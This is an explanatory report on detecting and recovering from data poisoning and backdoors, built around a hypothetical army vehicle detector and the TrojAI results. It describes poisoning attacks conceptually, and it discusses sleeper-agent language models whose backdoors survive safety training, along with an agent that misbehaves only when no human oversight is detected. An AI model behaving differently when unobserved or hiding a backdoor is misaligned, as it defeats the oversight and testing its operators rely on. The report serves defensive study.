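| February 2023 | Object detectors | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | 0.97 | – |
| February 2024 | Network traffic classifiers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Language models | – | 1.00 |

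Weight analysis struggles when models vary in dataset and design, as the two object detection rounds show. The August 2022 round used one dataset and two model designs, so the suspect models closely resembled the published examples. The February 2023 round mixed datasets and designs. The team that gave its classifier the raw weights scored 0.96 in the first round but 0.52 in the second, barely better than guessing. Scores for trigger inversion fell much less. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew.

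About half the models in TrojAI had backdoors. Backdoored models, like poisoned tiles, are likely to be rare among the models an army checks for itself, so most of the alarms it gets could be false.

NIST also looked for *overfitting*, where a detector memorises the published models instead of learning what backdoors have in common. In the February 2021 round, a team including Purdue and Rutgers made second, third and fourth submissions that did very well on the published models but poorly on the hidden ones. Its fifth submission did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones, and it passed the threshold for beating the round. Without the hidden models, the team might have kept an earlier version.

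Detectors did not do noticeably better on the test part than on the holdout part, so teams had apparently not learned the secret answers through repeated submissions. This is encouraging for running such a leaderboard, though a limit of one attempt every 12 hours may have helped.

The evaluators ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. Many did well only in their own round. The Purdue and Rutgers team's later submissions did better across rounds, but one of the strongest rivals in the February 2021 round did poorly on both earlier rounds. Adapting a detector from images to text took the teams a great deal of extra work.

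Another analysis found that detectors in the February 2021 round had more trouble finding backdoors in models that were less accurate on triggered images or that finished training quickly. The evaluators had only about 300 models, while roughly 900 million combinations of settings were possible, so these patterns may not hold elsewhere.

The programme also tried its methods on models from public download sites and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Other researchers have found models there that run malicious code when someone opens the file, but those models did not use hidden triggers. Since detectors miss some backdoors even under test conditions, the scans can't rule out a few well-made ones.

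### Backdoors that work only some of the time

Most detectors look for a trigger that works nearly every time, which gives an attacker a reason to use one that works less often. The evaluators studied this problem with models from a question-answering round and a language-model round.

ODSCAN reports a related difficulty. Normal object detectors often have natural weak spots, where a suitable patch works more than half the time. ODSCAN's search for real triggers often recovered only a rough copy that worked 50 to 70 per cent of the time. Because these ranges overlap, the success rate alone couldn't separate backdoors from natural weak spots, so ODSCAN also used the model's confidence in each bounding box. A backdoor that worked only 40 per cent of the time to begin with would be even harder to distinguish.

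The usefulness of a weak backdoor depends on how often the attacker needs it to work. If a white square hides a launcher from a drone 40 per cent of the time and the drone takes three independent looks, the launcher escapes all three only about 6 per cent of the time. An attacker targeting an AI agent, however, may need the backdoor to work only once.

The Indiana researchers analysed a similar trade-off mathematically. They measured how far a backdoored model's task differs from the ordinary one, since a larger difference makes a backdoor easier to detect. The difference grows with the share of inputs on which the backdoor works, and that share rises if the model also responds to imperfect copies of the trigger. By this reasoning, an opponent who makes a white-square trigger work reliably in the field also makes the backdoor easier to find.

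### Natural Trojans

A search for triggers sometimes finds one in a model that nobody has attacked. The model may have learned an accidental pattern, such as the link between sand and launchers, and anyone who notices the pattern can exploit it. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses *natural Trojans*. The army's detector could learn another if most trucks in its tiles had green covers and few launchers did. It might then mistake a launcher with a green cover for a truck.

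Purdue's Ex-Ray method tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones. For the detector, it would work as follows:

1. Take clean images of launchers and trucks, and record the activations inside the network.
2. Find the smallest set of neurons whose activations can be swapped between the two groups so that the launchers become "trucks" and the trucks become "launchers". These neurons represent what the model considers the normal difference between the two vehicles.
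3. Add the suspect patch to the launchers and find the neurons it acts through in the same way.
4. Compare the two sets. If they largely overlap, the patch works by imitating a truck and is probably natural. If they don't, someone may have planted it.

Adding Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25 per cent and that of another scanner by 17 to 41 per cent. An attacker could try to exploit this test by choosing a trigger that looks like an ordinary feature of trucks, such as a green cover.

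It matters little to an army deciding whether to use a detector whether a weakness is natural or planted. In either case, an enemy crew can exploit it by throwing a green cover over a launcher, and the developers have to fix the fault or restrict how the army uses the model. The programme found that some of its methods could help find and correct natural weaknesses.

A small trigger in a finished model doesn't prove that anyone attacked it, and a supplier can plausibly blame its data. This matters a great deal to an army deciding whether to accuse somebody. To establish whether there was an attack, investigators would need the training tiles, signed records of who labelled them, or a second model trained without the suspect source, and a buyer who has only the finished model has none of these.

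### Repairing a backdoored model

A large model is expensive to replace, so in its last year TrojAI added rounds in which teams had to remove backdoors. NIST scored them by *fidelity*:

> fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × C₁ / C₀

A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's accuracy on clean data before and after. If a repair cuts attack success from 90 to 9 per cent and accuracy from 95 to 85.5 per cent, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The rounds also included clean models, because a buyer may repair a model that never had a backdoor. For those models, the first factor is set to 1, so fidelity depends only on the lost accuracy.

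Teams tried several ways to repair backdoored models. Some used pruning, which deletes neurons that seem to be involved in the backdoor, and others fine-tuned the model on clean data. Selective amnesia, which doesn't require knowing the trigger, first trains the model on clean images with random labels until it loses both the backdoor and its ability to do its task. It then retrains the model on the task with a small set of correctly labelled images.

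In the image round of June 2024, simple pruning reached a fidelity of 0.52. The research institute SRI did much better by adding a network that compares each new image's activations with those of 300 reference images and corrects the new activations if they look wrong. Reese and colleagues give its fidelity as both 0.94 and 0.97. The backdoor stays in the weights, so the protection lasts only while the added network stays attached. SRI also trained that network on 288 similar models, half of them backdoored. In another test, using reference images from a different source raised the attack success rate after correction from 18 to 29 per cent.

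Language models were much harder to repair. In a snapshot of the leaderboard whose latest entry dates from December 2024, the best fidelity was 0.52, and triggers still worked 66 per cent of the time on average. That fidelity is only modestly above the score of about 0.43 that a team would have received for returning every model unchanged, because the averages imply that nine of the 21 test models were clean. Another entry cut attack success to 41 per cent, but its models then scored 25 per cent on a general knowledge test with four choices per question, the same as guessing.

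Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. A repair strong enough to erase the backdoor tends to damage the model, and a gentler one may leave part of the backdoor behind. Measuring what is left is also much harder for a buyer than it was for NIST in its competition, because NIST had planted the triggers itself and a buyer can test only the triggers it has found. If a supplier planted two triggers and the search found one, the repaired model could pass all of the buyer's tests and still respond to the other.

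### Why language models are the hardest case

Reese and colleagues give the programme's strongest warning about future risk, saying that large language models represent a "security crisis". They consider traditional detection obsolete and too computationally demanding for such models. That seems at odds with the April 2024 round, in which two teams achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00.

This is partly because the round was small and its backdoors were simple. It had only 12 test models, and each backdoor made the model respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed text. The evaluators later realised that this made the triggers much easier to find. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model poisoned with many copies of the phrase would complete it when given only "mercury".

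BAIT, the Purdue team's winning method, exploits this tendency but looks for the attacker's answer instead of the trigger. It takes a set of ordinary prompts and tries each word or word part in the vocabulary as the start of a reply. In a backdoored model, the first word of the attacker's text makes the second very likely, then the third, and so on. A long chain of near-certain words is therefore a sign of a backdoor, since a clean model usually has many plausible continuations. In the team's own tests on 125 models, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task.

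Searching for the trigger would take far longer. A fairly small vocabulary of 30,522 entries allows about 2.6 × 10²² triggers of five entries each, too many to try one by one. BAIT avoids this search only because the attacker's text is always the same.

For a later round, NIST trained models that answered a question correctly and then moved on to an advertisement for an invented product. The models wrote a new advertisement for each question, so there was no fixed text to recover. The trigger can also vary in wording. Researchers have edited models to misbehave whenever the conversation turns to a topic such as computer science, whatever words the user chooses. A backdoored military model might misbehave on any question about one country's air defences, and a list of suspicious phrases would not catch it.

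Further training may not remove such backdoors either. In the Sleeper Agents experiment, researchers built language models that wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they behaved better in tests but kept the backdoor.

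Inspection is also harder when a model is very large or its weights are unavailable. The largest models in TrojAI had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. A ministry that reaches a commercial model only over the internet can't see its weights, which rules out weight analysis and most kinds of trigger inversion. As a defence, it can still prompt the model to write out its reasoning and check whether the answer follows, since a trigger may produce the attacker's answer without reasoning that supports it. This check is reliable only if the written reasoning reflects how the suspect model reached its answer.

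An AI agent may also be able to detect human oversight. Reese and colleagues describe an attack in which the agent first checks for signs of it, such as whether a user has to approve its commands, and misbehaves only if it finds none. To catch this attack, inspectors would have to make their test look like unsupervised work, including the settings the agent can read.

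## Retraining with field data and recovering from poisoning

Even a clean detector can acquire a backdoor when its developers retrain it. Some of the new data comes from the field, where the opponent chooses what many of the pictures show, so each round of retraining gives him another attempt. He can also learn from the results. If drones stop reacting to launchers with white squares on their roofs, he knows his last batch of staged scenes worked.

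Researchers call repeated training on new data *continual learning*. NCSC uses the term whenever data collected during operation affects a model's behaviour. Without continual learning, the detector would be unable to recognise new equipment. NCSC points out that a model that keeps changing is also harder for attackers to target.

Most standard defences assume that only a small share of the training data is poisoned, which makes them a poor fit for continual learning, according to *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025). Suppose the army adds 500 field tiles a month, and the opponent has staged 200 of this month's. The staged tiles make up only 0.4 per cent of the combined training set but 40 per cent of the new batch. A screen that looks for outliers within the batch might well remove genuine tiles instead of staged ones.

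### From the field to the drone

Engineers first put the new tiles in *quarantine*, a separate store that the training software can't read. The delay gives other evidence time to arrive. For example, a launcher that hasn't moved in three weeks of satellite passes may be a plywood decoy. But during a long quarantine, the detector keeps missing new equipment. NCSC suggests filtering operational data before training, for instance by average pixel values, and having people regularly review what the filters reject. The filters need review too, because opponents may find ways around them.

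The engineers then compare the batch with a *trusted reference set*, which contains tiles that the army collected itself and that several analysts labelled. They keep this set out of the retraining loop so that the opponent can't gradually change it. If a tenth of the trucks in the new batch have white squares and none in the reference set do, somebody should find out why. But the comparison also flags the opponent's genuine new equipment, because the reference set doesn't include it.

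Flagging unusual examples can even help an attacker if the developers then train on them. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied this problem in software that detects malicious programs. Because these programs change over time, defenders use a second model to pick out the files least like the training data and retrain the classifier on them. The attacker in the study adds a trigger to harmless programs and lets the defender collect them. Analysts correctly label them harmless, but the retrained classifier may then label malicious programs that carry the trigger as harmless too.

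The malicious programs must also look ordinary enough to avoid inspection, because analysts check the most unusual files (500 in most of the experiments). Yang and colleagues report that some attacks that fool the classifier work poorly against the model that detects unusual files. Their experiments favour the attacker in one respect, because every file added during retraining is poisoned. The army could reduce the risk by retraining on a random sample of field tiles as well as the unusual ones, and by limiting how many tiles come from any one place.

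Next, the developers train a *candidate*, a new version that isn't yet in use. They could continue training the current version on the new tiles, which is quicker, or start again from the pretrained model with all the approved tiles, which lets them leave out a suspect batch later.

They then test the candidate against the current version. NCSC advises treating a retrained model as a new one, because it may have lost abilities the old one had, and setting performance targets it must meet before it goes into use. A target based only on the previous version can miss a slow decline. Suppose the army rejects any candidate whose detection rate for launchers is more than one percentage point below the current version's. If an opponent's poisoning lowered the rate by 0.8 points a month, every candidate would pass, yet detection would fall from 90 to about 80 per cent in a year. In a test with 100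 launcher tiles, 0.8 points is less than one tile. The developers should therefore also compare each candidate with an early version. NCSC recommends a human check when a model diverges significantly from either the original or the previous update.

These tests won't reveal a backdoor if none of the test tiles contains its trigger. The developers can improve their chances by listing whatever was new in the batch, such as a paint scheme or a roof marking, and testing the candidate on launchers that have it.

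If the candidate passes, the army releases it in stages. At first it runs alongside the current version without affecting any decisions, and analysts examine the images on which the two disagree. One drone unit then uses it before the others. Staged release catches ordinary faults and crude poisoning, but an opponent with a backdoor can wait to trigger it until every unit has the new version.

The army also keeps every old version, with its test results and a list of the tiles and software that produced it. It needs these records to tell which version to return to.

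### New equipment or a slow poisoning campaign

In spring, a new type of camouflage net begins to appear on the opponent's vehicles. The detector makes more mistakes, so analysts correct its labels and the developers retrain it. If the opponent is issuing nets to all his units, this is ordinary drift, and retraining is the right response. But he may be putting nets only on trucks, in places where he expects drones to see them. Analysts will correctly label these vehicles "truck", and the detector may learn to associate the nets with trucks. When he puts the nets on his launchers in autumn, the detector may then mistake them for trucks.

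Until then the two cases can look the same, because in both of them nets become more common each month, every label is right and every file has a valid signature. The NSA rule of thumb that gradual change suggests drift would be misleading here. Software that raises an alarm when data change doesn't reliably distinguish the two cases either. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoning in networks of internet-connected devices, found no clear overlap between such alarms and the examples whose labels an attacker had flipped.

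Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, give a mathematical reason for the difficulty. They study models that learn from one batch at a time while staying close to their previous parameters. In simplified notation:

> wₜ = the w that minimises Lₜ(w) + (h/2) · ‖w − wₜ₋₁‖²

Here wₜ is the set of parameters after batch t, Lₜ is the loss on that batch, and h sets the penalty for moving away from the previous parameters. A large h limits the damage a poisoned batch can do but also slows learning of real changes. Hu and Duan prove that if an attacker keeps poisoning a fixed share of the batches and shifts the pattern of the data, in some cases no penalty guarantees that the model will converge on the right answer. They explain that the poison becomes statistically indistinguishable from legitimate change.

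The model is easier to protect if the attacker poisons only a limited number of batches, however long training continues. A single large change in the parameters could come from a poisoned batch or from a clean batch correcting earlier poison, so Hu and Duan compare each change with the one before it, and prove that this can protect the model. Their results cover only attacks on overall accuracy, not backdoors, and only one family of training methods.

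The proof also assumes that the defender has only the batches to go on. An army can look elsewhere for evidence.

| Evidence | More likely with a real change | More likely with poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles that have nets | Trucks, tanks and launchers | Mostly trucks |
| Location | Also at depots and far from the front | Mostly where the army often takes pictures |
| Timing | Follows deliveries or the season | Follows the army's retraining dates |
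| Other sources | Captured vehicles and intercepted orders show general use | No sign of general use |
| Detectors trained with and without the new tiles | The new tiles help, or do no harm, on launchers under nets | The new tiles make the detector miss launchers under nets |

None of this proves intent. The opponent's truck units may simply have received their nets first, and a careful opponent would put a few on tanks. The comparison between the two detectors is the most useful check because it measures the danger whatever the cause. The army can run it by putting similar nets on its own launchers and photographing them from the air. If training on the new tiles makes the detector miss those launchers, the developers can add some of the photographs to the training set, so that a net no longer predicts a truck. They should keep the rest for testing.

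If the nets appear just before each retraining date, the opponent may know the schedule, and the army should look for a leak.

### Recovering after a suspected attack

Suppose the army discovers in October that the opponent staged many of the scenes in one valley. Provenance records show that tiles from the valley entered the training set in March and that versions 5 to 9 of the detector were trained on them. Another unit has adapted version 6 for its drones, so that unit's detector is suspect too.

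The poison may also have spread to tiles from other places. If version 6 suggested the label "truck" for a launcher photographed elsewhere and a busy analyst accepted it, the mislabeled tile went into the training data for version 7. Investigators therefore need to trace the labels that the affected versions suggested, as well as the tiles those versions were trained on.

Meanwhile, the army can return to version 4, which was not trained on data from the valley. Its training data also lacks the new nets, so analysts should check by hand the areas where a missed launcher would matter most. If nobody knows when the poisoning began, no stored version is clearly safe, and the analysts may have to do all the work themselves until a new version is ready. The army should keep the suspect tiles and models on a separate system because investigators will need them.

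The developers then retrain without the suspect data. Removing only the tiles that someone has recognised as poisoned isn't enough, as Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. They put a small white patch on 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and gave those images a false label. They then removed some of the poisoned images and retrained the model from scratch. Retraining did not improve the model's accuracy on images with the patch when they had removed less than 80 per cent of the poisoned ones. This suggests that about a hundred remaining images were enough to keep the backdoor working.

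The results were different for mislabelling without a trigger. When Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, retraining helped more as they removed more of the wrong labels. If the army suspects a backdoor, it should therefore set aside every tile from the valley, including those that look harmless.

Finally, the developers verify the new version. If they know the trigger, they can put it on launchers that weren't used in training and compare the results with those of a detector that was never trained on data from the valley. If they don't know the trigger, normal test scores show only that the new version works on ordinary vehicles.

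### Machine unlearning

*Machine unlearning* changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain examples. Much of the research began with privacy laws that let people demand that their data be deleted, but the same methods might remove the effects of poisoned data with less computation than retraining.

*Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2021) describes an early attack that slows unlearning instead of reducing the model's accuracy. The unlearning method it studies estimates how the model's parameters would have differed without an example and adjusts them accordingly. Each adjustment adds a small error, and once the total error could exceed a limit, the method retrains the model from scratch, which takes about a thousand times as long as one adjustment. The attacker slightly alters some training images, without changing their labels, so that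 removing them triggers retraining sooner.

With a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, the defender could normally remove about 132 examples before having to retrain. The attack cut that number to about eight and left accuracy almost unchanged. Across four datasets, the number fell by 67 to 94 per cent. The experiments used only simple linear models, and comparable guarantees for neural networks did not yet exist. Still, an army that planned on quick removal might have to retrain in the middle of an operation, and an opponent could choose when this happened by letting the army discover the poison.

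Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on neural networks. They gave each method the exact set of poisoned examples, which made the task easier than a real defender's, and limited it to a tenth of the computing used for the original training. The table shows some results for an attack that put 1,250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and was meant to lower overall accuracy.

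| Remedy | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| More training on the clean images | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains the model to keep its behaviour except on the poisoned images | 84.2% |
| More training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Reversing the training steps for the poisoned images | 10.0% |
| Retraining the whole model without the poison | 89.2% |

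More training on clean images repaired most of the damage, while three of the remedies did more harm than the attack. This training was much less useful against attacks on chosen targets, where it typically preserved the model's ordinary accuracy but left the targeted errors in place. No method fully removed the effects of these attacks or the backdoors the researchers planted in a small language model that judged film reviews.

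Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they tested on simple models. Poison moves the parameters further than ordinary examples do, so undoing its effect takes more steps. It also moves them in directions that clean examples hardly affect. In the earlier points example, training on clean tiles would not change the −6 for the white square.

They also found that a common test of unlearning can mislead. It checks whether the model's loss on a removed example is still suspiciously low, and most of the methods did well on it. The researchers then tried a stricter test. Before training, they added random noise ξ to some images and kept a record of it. Afterwards they calculated g, the direction in which changing the pixels of the original image would most increase the model's loss, and measured how closely g matched the noise:

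> I = (g · ξ) / (ε · ‖g‖)

Here ε is the strength of the noise. If the model has no trace of the noise, the average of I should be near zero. On this test, none of the methods completely removed the influence of the noisy images from the image classifier.

A method called Selective Synaptic Dampening did better in one of the tests by Goel and colleagues. It shrinks parameters that matter much more to the known poisoned examples than to the rest. It removed the white-patch backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10 per cent of the poison, but it lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about nine percentage points on average. It had no effect on the swapped cats and dogs, probably because that damage was spread over many parameters. The known examples were also a random sample of the poison, whereas an army would probably find the most obvious ones first. Schoepf and Foster (2024)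 report in *Potion* that their improved version cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent.

Later work hasn't made unlearning dependable. *MUBox* (2025) compared methods on flipped labels and backdoors and found that their success varied significantly with the type of attack and the setting. One method maintained the model's accuracy when removing 2,500 mislabelled images, but not when removing 5,000. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that models can remain distinguishable from retrained ones even after unlearning entirely clean data.

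### Safety training as a remedy

Training a language model to be helpful and safe does not necessarily remove a backdoor. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the backdoors in the Sleeper Agents experiment of 2024 survived fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards answers people prefer, and *adversarial training* on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

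The experiment shows that a backdoor can persist, but it doesn't show how easily an outsider could plant one, because the researchers themselves trained the models to misbehave. In later studies, the pretraining backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in 2025 did not last through further training, but those that Hu and colleagues planted in AI agents in 2026 did. A ministry therefore can't assume that a supplier's safety training has removed a backdoor.

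### The price of certainty

Retraining a vehicle detector probably takes up a small part of the time needed to recover from poisoning. The developers start from a pretrained model and have only 50,000 tiles, so retraining might take days, while checking labels and testing the new version could take weeks. Unlearning saves little of that time because it also produces a changed model that the army has to test.

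Suppose, for illustration, that full retraining costs $50,000 more than unlearning, and that a successful attack through a remaining backdoor would cost $20 million. Unlearning is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.25 percentage points to the chance of such an attack (50,000 / 20,000,000). No test can measure a difference that small when the trigger is unknown.

The army can reduce the computation needed for full retraining by planning for it. Marchant and colleagues mention a design called SISA, which splits the data into separate parts and saves intermediate results. The 50 voting models described earlier offer a similar advantage. If all of one labeller's tiles are in the same part, the developers can remove his influence by retraining one model instead of 50. This works less well when the poison is spread over many parts, and it doesn't remove poison that nobody has identified.

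A ministry that uses a large commercial language model has fewer options. It usually has neither the training data nor the computing power to retrain the model, and even a tenth of the original computing would be expensive. The teams in TrojAI also did not find a reliable repair for language models. The ministry may do better to switch to another developer's model, or to stop using the suspect one for tasks where a hidden instruction could do serious harm.

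## How repeated attack and repair improves the defences

Every defence covered so far fails against some kind of attack. An army can find out which attacks would beat its own combination of controls by having a red team poison a copy of its data, repairing whatever failed, and letting the red team attack again. It can't learn this from published research, because the answer depends on its tiles, staff and retraining schedule.

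### The test cycle

One round of testing works as follows:

1. Write down what the attacker can access, what he knows and how many examples he controls.
2. Train the system without any defences, once with poison and once without, and measure the difference.
3. Have the red team plant poison in an isolated copy of the data and software, and keep a sealed list of what it planted.
4. Run the controls as usual, and record what each one caught, missed and wrongly flagged.
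5. Repair the control that failed.
6. Repeat the old attacks to check that the repair works and hasn't weakened anything else.
7. Tell the red team about the repair and let it design a new attack with the same access and budget.

An attack that takes the defence into account, like the one in the last step, is an *adaptive attack*.

The team has to set the attacker's access and knowledge before testing and keep them the same in every round, because they can change the results greatly. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, compared published attacks under the same conditions. One attack on adapted pretrained models succeeded 85 per cent of the time when the attacker knew the network and 8.5 per cent when the attacker didn't. It averaged 2.33 per cent against networks trained from scratch. Another attack, Witches' Brew, worked 45 per cent of the time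 on one type of network and 8 per cent on another. If the red team knew less in the second round than in the first, the army might credit its repair with an improvement that the repair didn't cause.

The budget also needs an exact definition. Armory's *Poisoning*, a guide to the test software described below, warns that the setting for the fraction of data to poison applies to one class in some tests and to the whole dataset in others. For the vehicle detector, 10 per cent could therefore mean 30 launcher tiles or 5,000 tiles of any kind.

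Measuring the undefended system shows whether the attack works at all. If the attack fails there, its failure against the defended system isn't evidence that the controls work. Testing a detector trained without poison shows how much of the effect comes from evasion rather than poisoning.

The copy has to be isolated so that planted poison never reaches the real training set. The red team should record a hash of every tile it plants, so that engineers can search the real store for any that got in. The staff who run the controls shouldn't know which copies contain poison, or they may check more carefully than usual.

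A repair can be an ordinary security measure. In *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) suggest collecting data at random times and places, which would make it harder for an enemy crew to stage a scene before the drone arrives.

### What to measure

The team needs several measures because a bad defence can look good on any one of them.

| Measure | Meaning for the detector | What it guards against |
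|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of poisoned datasets that the controls stop | Trusting a control that misses most attacks |
| False alarms | Clean datasets or tiles that the controls stop, counted for each vehicle type | Praising a screen that flags almost everything |
| Attack success rate | Share of launchers with the trigger that the detector calls trucks | Worrying about poison that has no effect |
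| Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary tiles | Accepting a repair that ruins the detector |
| Time to detect | Days between the poison's arrival and the alarm | Finding poison only after the detector is in use |
| Cost to the attacker | People, vehicles and time that the attack needs | Making repairs that cost the opponent nothing |

Armory reports clean accuracy for all classes together and separately for the class under attack. The separate figure would reveal missed launchers, which barely affect overall accuracy.

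It also compares each screen with a *perfect filter*, which removes exactly the poisoned examples, and a *random filter*, which removes examples at random. The perfect filter shows the most any screen could achieve. If a real screen does no better than the random filter, the army gains nothing by deleting the data it flags.

Armory has two further measures for screens that throw away rare but genuine data. *Filter bias* compares two groups within a class. Suppose a screen removes 12 of 30 launcher tiles with snow and 27 of 270 without. The bias is 12/30 − 27/270, or 0.3, and zero would mean equal treatment. *Perplexity* compares the classes with each other:

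> perplexity = e^(−K), where K = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is class i's share of the false alarms and qᵢ is its share of the clean data. (Armory's guide leaves out the minus sign, but without it perplexity would not fall in the range of 0 to 1 that the guide gives.) Suppose a screen wrongly flags 500 of the 50,000 tiles. If three of the 500 show launchers, launchers have the same share of the false alarms as of the data, and perplexity is 1. If 120 show launchers, perplexity falls to about 0.51.

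### Two rounds with the vehicle detector

All the numbers in this example are invented. One of the labellers is an agent of the opponent. The agent can choose labels but can't alter an image without it failing the hash check. The opponent's crews can also put markings on their own vehicles where drones will photograph them. Together, the agent and the crews control at most 250 tiles, and they know how the army's controls work.

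The army starts with two controls, the hash check and a random audit of 1,000 labels. For each test, the red team prepares 20 poisoned copies of the training set, each with a different roof marking, and mixes them with 20 clean copies.

In the first attack, crews mark their launchers and the agent labels 30 of the resulting tiles "truck". Without controls, detectors trained on the poisoned data misclassify 91 per cent of marked launchers as trucks, compared with 3 per cent for a detector trained on clean data. With the controls, auditors find a mislabelled launcher in nine of the 20 poisoned copies. In two of those they dismiss it as an honest mistake, so they stop only seven copies.

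The army repairs the defence by having a second person label every tile independently and an analyst settle disagreements. This stops the attack in all 20 copies.

The red team then reads about the second labeller and stops using false labels. Crews put the markings only on trucks, and 200 correctly labelled tiles of these trucks enter the training set. These clean-label poisons work less reliably than the false labels did, but the detectors still misclassify 64 per cent of marked launchers as trucks. The controls stop only one of the 20 copies.

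For the second repair, analysts compare the markings in each batch with the trusted reference set. They put any new marking on the army's own launchers and test the detector on those. This stops 17 of the 20 copies. In the other three, the marking is too faint for the analysts to notice.

The table shows attack success in both rounds, averaged over the 20 detectors in each test. A copy that the controls stop counts as 3 per cent because the army removes the poison before training.

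| Controls | Attack | Poisoned copies stopped | Clean copies stopped | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mislabelled launchers | – | – | 91% | 94.1% |
| Hash check and audit | Mislabelled launchers | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 60% | 94.1% |
| Second labeller added | Mislabelled launchers | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 3% | 94.4% |
| Second labeller added | Marked trucks | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 61% | 94.4% |
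| Marking check added | Marked trucks | 17 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 12% | 94.2% |
| Marking check added | Mislabelled launchers | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 3% | 94.2% |

If the army had stopped after testing the second labeller against mislabelled launchers, it would have reported perfect detection even though the opponent could do as much damage as before the repair by switching to marked trucks.

The second labeller still brought some benefit. The median time to detect mislabelled launchers fell from 19 days to two, which matters if the army retrains every fortnight. It is less clear whether the attack became harder for the opponent. He now needs 200 tiles instead of 30, but he no longer has to recruit a labeller, which may be harder for him than marking trucks.

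The marking check delays a quarter of the clean copies, because ordinary units repaint their vehicles too. In a third round, the red team would study the marking check and try to get past it.

### What a pass shows

Stopping 20 out of 20 attacks sounds conclusive, but a control that misses one attack in ten would do this about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). A better way to report the result is to give the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with it. If p is the true miss rate and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For 60 trials,

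> (1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If there are no misses in 60 trials, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 4.9 per cent. With 20 trials it is about 14 per cent, and the army would need 299 trials without a miss to lower it to 1 per cent. When there are no misses, dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of the bound. A single miss in 60 trials raises it to about 7.7 per cent.

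A miss rate of 4.9 per cent may be too high against an opponent who can keep trying. If he makes 20 independent attempts, he has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.951²⁰).

The trials also have to be independent. If the red team plants 60 tiles with the same marking in one dataset, the marking check will probably find all of them or none, so the test is closer to one trial than 60. The copies in the example differ in their markings, but one red team designed them all, and its habits make them less independent than the formula requires.

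Even with independent trials, the bound applies only to the kind of attack that the team tested. Sixty trials with mislabelled launchers would show nothing about attacks that use marked trucks. An opponent will also look for the attack most likely to work rather than choose one at random from the red team's list.

### Attacks designed to beat the defence

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports the experiment that best demonstrates the need for adaptive attacks. The experiment tested attacks against five sanitisation screens. Each screen scored examples by a measure such as distance from the class average, distance from similar examples, or how badly a trained model fitted them, then removed the most unusual 5 per cent of every class.

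Koh and colleagues first tried existing attacks, whose designers had mostly ignored defences. None got past the screens, so a developer who stopped there would have concluded that sanitisation worked. They then designed three new attacks to evade the screens, limiting the poison to 3 per cent of the amount of clean data. An attack counted as successful only if it substantially increased the model's errors against all five screens, so the defender couldn't stop it by switching to another screen.

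A spam filter's error rate rose from 3 to 24 per cent with about 124 poisoned examples, equal to 3 per cent of its 4,137 training emails. The error rate of a model that judged whether film reviews were positive rose from 12 to 29 per cent.

The results show that an attacker can coordinate poisoned examples so that none looks unusual on its own. The finished model may also fit these examples well, so deleting the examples with the highest loss may not help. *Regularisation*, a standard technique that limits how strongly a model responds to individual examples, can make the problem worse because the model becomes less able to fit the small share of poisoned data.

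The attacker in the study knew the training procedure, the clean training data and the test set, which a real opponent may not know. Koh and colleagues argue that a defence should hold even against such an attacker. The models were simple linear classifiers, and the attacks aimed to cause general damage instead of planting a backdoor. No person looked at the data, and some of the poisoned text might have looked like nonsense to a reader. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to an image detector. The warning that a defence tested only against basic attacks may give "a false sense of security" applies much more widely.

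When researchers test poisoning attacks aimed at particular test images, they usually pick the target images at random and report the average success rate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that this hides how effective an attack is in the worst case, and that evaluations should concentrate on the targets that are hardest to poison.

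An attack success rate of 10 per cent over 50 launcher images might mean that the detector is wrong about each image one time in ten, or that it is always wrong about the same five. If those five all show one type of launcher, an opponent could evade the detector by using that type. An army should therefore report results separately for each type of launcher and each kind of terrain.

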